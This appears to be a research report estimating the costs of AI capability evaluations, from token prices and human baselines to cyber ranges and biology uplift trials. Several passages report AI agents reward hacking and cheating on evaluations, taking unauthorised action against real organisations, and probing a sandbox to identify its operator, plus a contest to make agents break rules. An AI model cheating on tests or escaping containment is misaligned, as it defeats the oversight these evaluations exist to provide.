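The best evidence on prices comes from general benchmarks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

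The total cost can rise even as the price of computing falls, because the best model a year later reaches a higher score, and the extra performance takes far more computing. In the researchers' example, the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computing, so the total cost rises tenfold.

Suppose a test costs $1,000 to run on today's best model. At these rates, running it a year from now would cost $100 to $200 on a model that matches today's score, and $3,000 to $18,000 on the best model available then. A company that is content with today's performance can pay the lower price, but evaluators pay the higher one because their job is to find out what the newest model can do.

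The price study's evidence is weaker for agentic work than its headline suggests. For graduate-level science questions, prices fall an estimated 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark and the closest of the three to a cyber task, the estimate is 4.7-fold, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which is consistent with no fall.

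The rise at the frontier is uncertain too, because only five to seven models per benchmark set new records. Costs also started very low, which left plenty of room to spend more. Among the models that offered the best value on the science questions, the median cost of running the whole benchmark was 8 cents. The period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and a change like that may not happen every year. Cyber evaluators already allow tens of millions of tokens per run, so an 18-fold annual rise in their costs seems unlikely to last.

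Recent prices don't follow a smooth trend. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general intelligence index at about 40% of the cost per task. Two months later, the price per token fell with GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for running GPT-6 Astra on a general benchmark of unfamiliar games. The most intensive reasoning setting was the cheapest. In one set of results, the model scored 17.5% for $38,166 at low effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. A model that reasons more at each step may need fewer steps, so cutting its reasoning to save money can raise the total cost.

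### Expensive tests as early warning

Because prices are falling, evaluators have reason to spend more than most attackers would today. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that an expensive test shows what many people will soon be able to do cheaply. If evaluators test a model only on a small budget, a dangerous ability may become widely affordable before anyone has prepared for it. Cottier roughly guessed, in a short talk, that thorough and timely evaluation of AI capabilities in general might cost millions of dollars a year.

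The price trend gives a rough estimate of how much warning evaluators get by outspending attackers. If the cost of an ability falls tenfold a year, an evaluator who spends ten times what an attacker can afford sees that ability about one year before the attacker can afford it. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the same spending gives about 17 months of warning. Cottier used a faster range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and at the top of it the warning would shrink to about four months. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to measuring the cost of a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. Newer models often use more tokens, so the price per token overstates the fall in cost.

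Cheaper models may also be less capable than their scores suggest. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, much of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle, and those below a certain size probably can't work as strong general agents. A small model might match a larger one on capture-the-flag tasks but still fail partway through a long attack.

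I think a weaker form of Cottier's argument holds despite these objections. Testing with large budgets reveals some of the abilities that will become cheap, but it can't reveal abilities that today's models lack at any price, and how much warning it gives is uncertain.

### Are agents getting more expensive relative to people?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord raised the separate concern that long time horizons partly reflect high spending if the cost of an agent's work rises faster than the length of the tasks it can do. He used a METR chart showing how each model's 50% time horizon grew with the money spent per task. He divided the cost by the horizon to get an hourly rate, with hours measured by how long the work takes a human.

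METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. The models' hourly costs at their most economical points ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The models cost far more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's newer models might be too high.

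A later reply used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the estimated cost of each successful run with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio had not risen across model generations. Even when the reply counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as a person, time horizons doubled about every three months.

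The two results differ mainly because Ord divided a spending limit by a time horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But GPT-5 reached a horizon of that length on METR's chart only when the limit was above $10 per task, because successes on much longer tasks also raise the estimated horizon. In effect, Ord divided the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. Another weakness of the chart is that its low-budget results came from cutting off runs that had been set up with larger budgets, so a model that gave its answer late in a run looked worse than it would have if it had been given the smaller budget from the start.

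The reply has the better evidence on whether AI work is getting more expensive relative to human work, because it covers more models and uses the cost of real runs. However, the critic had to estimate most of those costs from total token counts, assuming an equal split between input and output. Counting only successes also favours tasks that happen to be cheap. When the critic included failures, the ratio of AI to human cost rose for some reasoning models but still showed no upward trend.

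Evaluators, however, also have to pay for failed runs. They set a limit before they know which runs will succeed, and a failed run often uses all of it. Ord's figures are therefore a poor guide to the price of AI labour, but a better guide to the budget an evaluator needs.

The reply is also less reassuring for evaluators than for employers. If a run always costs 3% as much as the human labour, and the human labour needed for the longest feasible task doubles every three months, the cost of a run also doubles every three months, rising 16-fold in a year. With AISI's slower doubling time of 4.7 months, the rise is about sixfold. Both figures fall within the 3- to 18-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues found at the frontier, although their benchmarks had no comparable increase in task length. Evaluators whose tests stay at the limit of what models can do should expect the cost of each run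 to rise several-fold every year, even if AI remains much cheaper than human labour.

### What would a human budget look like?

What a person would be paid for the same task may be a more natural limit on an agent's spending than a round number of tokens. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that many benchmarks let an agent spend only a few dollars on work that would cost hundreds if a person did it. WeirdML, for example, has 19 machine-learning challenges that would each take a person a few hours. Recent models would probably score much higher if evaluators let them spend as much as a person would cost.

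The same applies to a cyber range. At $120 an hour, 20 hours of expert work on The Last Ones would cost $2,400. For the same money, an attacker who would otherwise hire an expert could buy 28 full-length runs with Claude Opus at $85 each, or one far longer run. Ten $2,400 runs would cost up to $24,000, compared with $850 at AISI's current limit. That seems a reasonable price for ruling out a serious danger if the model is still making progress at the usual limit, but the money would be wasted on a model that has clearly stalled.

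METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Beyond that amount, the person becomes better value than the agent. The measure includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens and wages, which makes it useful for tests of automated AI research.

METR tried its expenditure horizon metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents more than $10,000 each in six long runs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the training method, but the gains disappeared when METR rechecked them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made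 real but small improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

These results don't cover current frontier models. The Decoder notes that METR tested only older models, not newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The estimate of human costs is also very rough.

METR's six runs, at $10,000 each, cost at least $60,000 in total and covered only one problem, with one run per configuration. Experiments on GPUs made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. If the rest went on tokens, halving the price of tokens would have cut the total by only 5–15%. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less, but falling token prices do little to reduce the cost of tests of AI research.

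The measure will also stop working if models become good enough. If an agent gives better value than a person at every budget, there is no budget at which they perform equally, so the expenditure horizon has no value. METR suggests comparing what people and agents would have to spend to reach the same score, which still works in that case. An evaluator would then know how much cheaper the agent is, but would no longer have a human budget at which it makes sense to stop.

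### Computing and staff

Computing is a small share of the cost of most assessments today, but that share will probably grow. Asked about the cost of safety evaluations, Ord guessed that the amount of computing evaluators can usefully use is growing faster than they can sustainably hire people. He added that rising computing costs may affect METR's tasks more than safety tests, because METR deliberately measures longer and longer tasks.

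Computing's share of an evaluation budget could rise quickly. Suppose an evaluator spends 5% of its budget on computing and 95% on staff. If computing costs grow sixfold a year, in line with AISI's slower doubling time, and staff costs grow 50% a year, computing would take 17% of the budget after one year. After two years, computing costs would have grown 36-fold and staff costs would have more than doubled, bringing computing's share to 46%.

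## What does it cost to build the tests and hire the experts?

Evaluators spend much of their money before they test a model. They pay experts to write, check and attempt tasks, and engineers to keep the test environment secure. Few organisations publish a budget for this work. A METR post about a $1.9 million laboratory trial with human participants gives one of the few public comparisons. It puts the estimated cost of two biology benchmarks at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

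### Two biology benchmarks

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for scientific research, made LAB-Bench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about tasks such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. METR's post gives no source for the $2.9 million, but Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a grant of almost exactly that size, $2,946,250 over two years, for FutureHouse to create benchmarks of biology research.

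The $2.9 million is therefore probably the size of a grant, not what LAB-Bench cost. The cost could be lower, because the grant was for more than one benchmark and FutureHouse expected to reuse its question-writing process for later ones. It could also be higher, if FutureHouse added its own money.

The origin of the VCT figure is less clear. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the test with support from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* confirms the support but gives no amount. In a later round, in December 2025, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, an average of about $455,000 each, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The $0.4 million estimate for VCT is close to that average, but this is weak evidence because those grants were for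 other projects.

VCT has 322 questions, so $0.4 million is about $1,240 per question, which seems plausible for questions like these. SecureBio worked with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and many of the questions came from practical problems in the experts' own experiments. If one virologist spent five hours on each question and two others each spent an hour checking it, then at $100 an hour the experts would cost $700 per question, or about $225,000 for the whole test. That would leave $175,000 for SecureBio's staff and other expenses.

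VCT is less expensive than LAB-Bench, but Epoch AI judges it substantially more informative about biological risk, partly because it tests the unwritten practical knowledge someone would need to create a pathogen. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general.

Extra work on a finished benchmark can be cheap. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000, about 9% of the estimated cost of building VCT, to measure how well virologists do on the test when they work as a group. A separate grant of $18,550 paid for an online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests.

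A general benchmark can cost as much as a specialised one. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.7 million over two years for the Center for Open Science to build a benchmark of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct research. The benchmark does not test for dangerous capabilities, but its funding suggests that FutureHouse's grant was not unusually large for a two-year project.

### Writing agentic tasks and keeping them working

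For an agentic task, the evaluator has to write instructions, prepare the files or network the model will work on, and build software to score the result. Someone then has to complete the task to prove it is possible.

In the AXRP podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein said that creating tasks is the most expensive and difficult part of METR's time-horizon work. METR can sometimes adapt existing work, which also makes a task more realistic, but staff still have to convert it to METR's format.

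METR has also tried buying tasks from outsiders. In *Bounty*, a call for difficult tasks, it asked for tasks that a contractor would charge at least $1,000, and ideally more than $5,000, to complete. That fee doesn't include the payment to the task's author. Timing a contractor on a $5,000 task would cost METR roughly $5,000 per attempt.

Salaries give a rough price for tasks written by staff. METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff* lists pay of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is about $143 to $252 an hour, before benefits and office costs. AISI says its evaluation suites took "thousands of hours" to build. At METR's rates, every thousand hours would cost $143,000 to $252,000 in pay, though AISI, a government body, probably pays less.

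The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build. At METR's rates, one person working full-time for that long would cost $119,000 to $210,000, and a team of three would cost $357,000 to $629,000. The team size is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out computing and SpecterOps's fees.

Tasks also need repairs. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53. If all 68 came from the original suite, 40% of it was removed or updated within a year of publication. Some instructions were confusing, some scoring software had errors, and some tasks made it easy to get a high score without doing the intended work ("reward hacking"). If each update took a researcher one day, the 53 updates cost about $61,000 to $107,000.

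### Human baselines

METR has published more about its human baselines than most evaluators have about theirs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours were spent on 558 attempts at tasks from RE-Bench and from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, because the other attempts were at tasks lasting seconds.

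Rein could not recall the exact cost of the HCAST baselines, but estimated it at between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pay rates support the upper part of that range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, and METR's undated advert *Contractor Software Engineers* offers $100. At those rates, 2,529 hours would cost $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. Those hours include RE-Bench, so HCAST alone would cost somewhat less.

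Other employers pay similar rates. Mercor's *ML Research Engineer* advert offers $75 to $90 an hour for attempting open-ended machine-learning research tasks under a fixed limit on time and computing.

Failed attempts raise the cost of a usable baseline because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. Of the 558 attempts, 286 succeeded, so METR paid for 8.8 hours of work per success, although the average attempt lasted about 4.5 hours. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and some gave up early because the payment scheme rewarded them for moving on to a task they could finish.

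According to its advert, METR also pays bonuses. Everyone who completes a task earns an extra $50 for each hour the task takes on average, and the fastest person earns another $100 per hour. If two people each spend an hour on a one-hour task and only one succeeds, METR pays $200 in wages and $150 in bonuses, so a success costs $350 per hour of task length.

RE-Bench had a simpler design, because every expert worked for a fixed eight hours and tried to get the best score. METR collected 71 expert attempts on its seven problems, as Hugging Face notes. If all of them lasted eight hours, they took 568 hours, which would cost $56,800 at $100 an hour. Bonuses on the advertised terms could add as much as $34,000. Each expert also needed one to six H100 GPUs, which would cost $1,400 to $8,500 in total at Hugging Face's prices. The whole baseline would therefore have cost between $58,000 and $99,000.

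The next table shows costs for longer tasks, all calculated from these rates. A day is 8 hours, a week is 40 and a month is 167, the figure Kwa and colleagues use.

| Task length | One attempt at $50 an hour | One attempt at $100 an hour | Two attempts, one success, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $400 | $800 | $2,800 |
| One week | $2,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| One month | $8,350 | $16,700 | $58,450 |

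METR's current test suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. One successful human baseline for each would cost about $87,000 in total if every task took a day, $434,000 if every task took a week, and $1.8 million if every task took a month.

The month-long figures are probably too low. Success rates on METR's longer tasks were often below 50%, and if only one attempt in four succeeded, a month-long baseline would cost about $92,000. Recruitment would also be harder because, as Lee points out, many programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a test. Higher pay might persuade some of them, but the figures in the table don't include any increase in rates.

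Evaluators can avoid these costs by estimating how long a task takes people instead of timing them, and they usually do this for long tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. At $350 per hour of task length, timing people on the other 26 would cost from $73,000 (if each took 8 hours) to $273,000 (if each took 30). Even the higher figure is below the bottom of METR's salary range for one researcher, so finding suitable people and managing their work may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

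Estimated task times can be poor substitutes for measured ones. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task the contributor built that nobody completed under METR's baseline conditions. METR based its estimate of the task's length mainly on the hours reported by a single playtester, whom the contributor had found. The contributor also distrusts the measured times for difficult tasks, because METR mostly stopped people after eight hours and counted only the successes, which left anyone who would have succeeded in twelve hours out of the average.

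AISI has similar gaps in its cyber tests. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and these have few human baselines.

Who is hired matters as much as how many. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A contractor who charges half as much per hour may cost several times more per task. The two groups' times also lead to different estimates of how hard a task is. Contractors are the better comparison for an attacker who has never seen a system, and staff are the better comparison for a model that automates a company's own research.

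### Contractors, red-teamers and unpublished flaws

Developers hire specialised firms for skills and materials they lack. SecureBio, for example, runs its own biology tests on models before release. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test follows the format of VCT but covers the practical techniques that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. A developer that hires SecureBio gets private questions, expert scores for comparison and people who can interpret the results. In cybersecurity, Irregular and SpecterOps supply test challenges or help build cyber ranges.

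Prices for this work are hard to find. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, describes a contract to support AISI's research and evaluations. The government awarded the contract without advertising it first, and weighted quality at 70% and price at 20%. A buyer with those priorities may well pay more than the lowest market rate.

In late 2024, AISI also ran a bounty programme that paid outside individuals and organisations to build tests of autonomous systems, and sought to license scaffolds that improved models' performance. Licensing lets an evaluator buy some of its elicitation tools instead of paying staff to develop them.

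Public contests are another way to pay for expert work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules, and AISI judges reviewed disputed cases. Gray Swan also had to pay for staff, software and the computing needed to run the models. The contest tested safeguards, so its cost is only a rough guide to the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities.

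Hourly rates give a rough estimate of the cost of expert red-teaming of a model's capabilities. Four experts working full-time for two weeks would put in 320 hours. METR has advertised pay of $100 to $250 an hour, including bonuses, and at those rates the experts would cost $32,000 to $80,000. Virologists and specialists in attacking browsers could well charge more, and a contracting firm would add overheads.

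The materials for a cyber test can cost more than the experts. Published software flaws may be in a model's training data, so a harder test needs unpublished ones. EquiStamp, an evaluation contractor, puts the price of one unpublished flaw at $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a test the size of OpenAI's 20-flaw browser test for Astra would need $1 million to $2 million worth of unpublished flaws.

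An unpublished flaw also quickly becomes less useful for testing. Once someone discloses it, it may appear in later models' training data. If the software's maker fixes it, the evaluator has to keep an old version running, and the test becomes less informative about current systems.

The best AI models can now find new flaws, so evaluators could use them to look for flaws more cheaply. But this would bias the test, because flaws found by one model would be a poor measure of whether another model can find flaws the first one missed.

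### Reading what the model did

A score can be too high because the model cheated, or too low because the test software broke. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to review test runs routinely.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first tries out scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before METR settles the score. The computing should take about a day, but faults often force METR to restart runs, and the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

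Staff costs depend on how much the staff read. Suppose METR flags 5% of 1,000 runs and two people each spend an hour on every flagged run. The review would take 100 hours and cost $14,300 to $25,200 at the salaries in METR's job advert. If one person instead spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 runs, the review would take 500 hours and cost $71,500 to $126,000. At AISI's March average of $10 per run, computing for all 1,000 runs would cost $10,000, less than even the lighter review.

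Longer tasks produce longer transcripts, which add to the reading. Better software can reduce it. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. People still have to judge whether a clever shortcut counts as cheating or as the skill the test was meant to measure.

METR also reviews its human participants, recording their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

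### Secure test environments

In 2026, AI agents in cyber evaluations took unauthorised action against real organisations outside the tests. On 1 October, AISI publicly described the security changes it had recently made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Evaluators who run dangerous cyber tests now have to keep spending on security, because each new model may be better at escaping an environment that contained the last one.

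AISI's other work gives an idea of what that expense includes. In March it released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. In April it placed an agent inside a sandbox on its own research platform to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the platform. Evaluators have to repeat checks like these whenever the platform or the models change.

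Judging by staff time alone, two security engineers on METR's advertised researcher salaries would cost roughly $571,000 to $1 million a year, or $29,000 to $50,000 per assessment if the organisation runs 20 a year. An organisation that tests only four models a year would need the same protection, so it would pay $143,000 to $252,000 for each one.

Security also limits which suppliers an evaluator can use. METR protects its private tasks by running open models only through providers that keep no data, which may rule out the cheapest provider. For unreleased models, it has to set up access controls before testing. These steps add staff time to every assessment.

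Sharing software keeps some of these costs down. METR built its own system for running evaluations in 2023, then moved to Inspect, AISI's free alternative, in January 2026. The move took some work, including running five models on both systems to check whether the results matched. Two of the models scored significantly higher on the old system.

### Saturation as depreciation

A test loses value as models improve, and the sooner it saturates, the fewer models its building cost can be spread over. A $2 million test that is used on ten models in the one year it stays useful costs $200,000 per model. The table applies the same calculation to the two biology benchmarks, using hypothetical numbers of models.

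| Cost to build | 3 models | 10 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million (VCT) | $133,000 | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| $2 million (example) | $667,000 | $200,000 | $67,000 |
| $2.9 million (LAB-Bench) | $967,000 | $290,000 | $97,000 |

How long a test stays useful depends on what evaluators use it for. When SecureBio and its partners published VCT in 2025, several models already outperformed most virologists on it, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. A low score could have helped rule out danger, but the best models scored too high for that. VCT remained useful for longer as a way to rank models. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that outperformed every expert.

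METR makes the same point about benchmarks in general in its post on the laboratory trial. Evaluators can rerun benchmarks on new models, but much of their value came from showing that models did worse than experts, and models overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months.

METR's own time-horizon suite is becoming less useful too. The *Progress Report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated" soon after the January expansion more than doubled the number of long tasks. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours.

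AISI can still calculate time horizons from its cyber suite only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Keeping the limit costs nothing, but an evaluator who needs to measure a model's full ability has to pay for harder tasks.

Lee suggests that METR could add tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, and longer ones, which he expects would keep the suite useful for at least a couple of years. If METR added ten tasks of each of those three lengths, one successful baseline per task would cost $980,000 in total at $350 per hour of task length, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

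That money might not extend the suite's life by two years. METR's longest tasks now take about 30 hours, so a maximum of 160 hours would be about 5.3 times as long, or 2.4 doublings. METR estimates that models' time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the new tasks would add only 7 to 10 months.

METR added results for eight models between early February and early May 2026. At that pace, about 20 models would take the new tasks before they saturated, and the baselines would cost about $49,000 per model. To last another 7 to 10 months, the next extension would need tasks 5.3 times longer again, and baselines for the same number of tasks would cost about $5.2 million. Unless evaluators find cheaper ways to measure human performance, they will probably have to rely on estimates for most of their longest tasks, as METR already does.

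## What does a trial with human participants cost?

The largest published laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do biology cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Hardly any other trial has a published budget, so this one is the best starting point for estimating the cost of other designs.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight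 weeks.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants five tasks chosen to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

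Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the widest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded.

Making the comparison trustworthy took a lot of organising. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups. The groups worked in separate spaces on laptops that blocked email and messaging, and the internet group's laptops also blocked AI tools. Two couriers collected and mixed the samples so the staff assessing them couldn't tell which group each came from. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol. Righetti says the trial took a team of four more than a year.

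Dividing the $1.9 million by the numbers in the paper gives these unit costs:

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled participant-hour | 23,868 | $80 |
| Participant | 153 | $12,400 |
| Participant who attended at least 35 sessions | 128 | $14,800 |
| Participant who completed the core tasks | 9 | $211,000 |

The $80 average covers all costs, including staff, laboratory space and materials. Participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, but Hong and colleagues don't give the rates. At an assumed $20 an hour, pay would come to about $477,000, a quarter of the total. Four staff at an assumed $150,000 each for a year would cost $600,000, nearly a third. That would leave about $820,000 for the laboratory, equipment, materials and other costs.

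### Why low success rates make a trial expensive

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with only nine successes among 153 people, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

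The organisers had expected many more successes. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and they calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. For the internet group, the pilot estimate for growing cells was close, at 53%, but the estimates for assembling DNA (58.5% expected, 18% actual) and producing virus (42% expected, 12% actual) were far too high.

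Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

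> people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen significance level and power. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The part in square brackets is about 0.176 and the squared difference is about 0.00436, so each group needs about 317 people, or 634 in all. That is more than four times as many as took part.

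If spending rose in proportion, a trial of that size would cost $7.9 million. The table shows how the cost changes with the success rates. Its last column assumes that half of the original $1.9 million was a fixed cost, which would be the same for a larger trial.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Cost in proportion | Cost if half is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (pilot estimate) | 66 | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
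| 12% | 27% (forecast) | 105 | $2.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (tripling) | 99 | $2.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (doubling) | 317 | $7.9 million | $4.9 million |
| 6.6% | 9.9% (half as much again) | 1,086 | $27 million | $14.4 million |

All of these costs are calculated, and the formula is an approximation that slightly understates the numbers needed when successes are rare.

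A larger trial could cost less per participant because the tasks, software and blinding would not have to be set up again. Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed, but the saving he describes comes from giving another model to participants who have already been recruited, which is easy to do. Adding a model to the list that one group can choose from costs little, but comparing two models with each other requires another group. A third group of 77 people would add $956,000 at the average cost per participant, or about half that if half the budget is fixed.

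Laboratory space limits the savings. Active Site fitted its participants in by running morning and afternoon sessions of about 77 people each. In the same laboratory, 634 people would need five eight-week rounds. That would spread the equipment cost, but the models would change between rounds. They changed even within this trial, with GPT-5 arriving on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

A trial can be worth its price even if it cannot detect a doubling of the success rate. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6% takes about 80 people per group, close to the number Active Site had. The $1.9 million therefore bought fairly good evidence against a very large effect. A doubling would also matter to anyone worried about how many people could build a virus, but the trial provided little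 evidence about one, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

### Getting more from the same participants

Organisers can also raise a trial's power by measuring more than final success. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

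These extra measurements cost far less than recruiting another 481 people, but they are weaker evidence, because a person who gets further before failing still hasn't made a virus. The researchers designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a basis for a release decision.

Easier tasks would also reduce the number of participants needed. If 30% of people succeeded without AI and 60% with it, 39 people per group would be enough. But results on an easy task are weaker evidence of whether a beginner could make a weapon, and if nearly everyone in the internet group succeeds, AI can't raise the success rate much.

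### Three cheaper designs

**A small laboratory pilot.** For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five used the internet and OpenAI's o1. They had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless protein, and could restart once if they failed.

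On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days' work, compared with one of the five who had the internet but no AI. After the second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the internet group.

Those numbers can't show whether AI helped. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least as favourable to it as three successes against one would still occur about a quarter of the time. With five people per group, only a near-total effect, such as five successes against one, would be distinguishable from chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what participants could have done without that help.

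The pilot was more useful for finding out how things go wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should describe such failures in detail instead of aiming for statistical significance. That seems right for a pilot, but a developer that has to apply a threshold still needs some estimate of the size of the effect.

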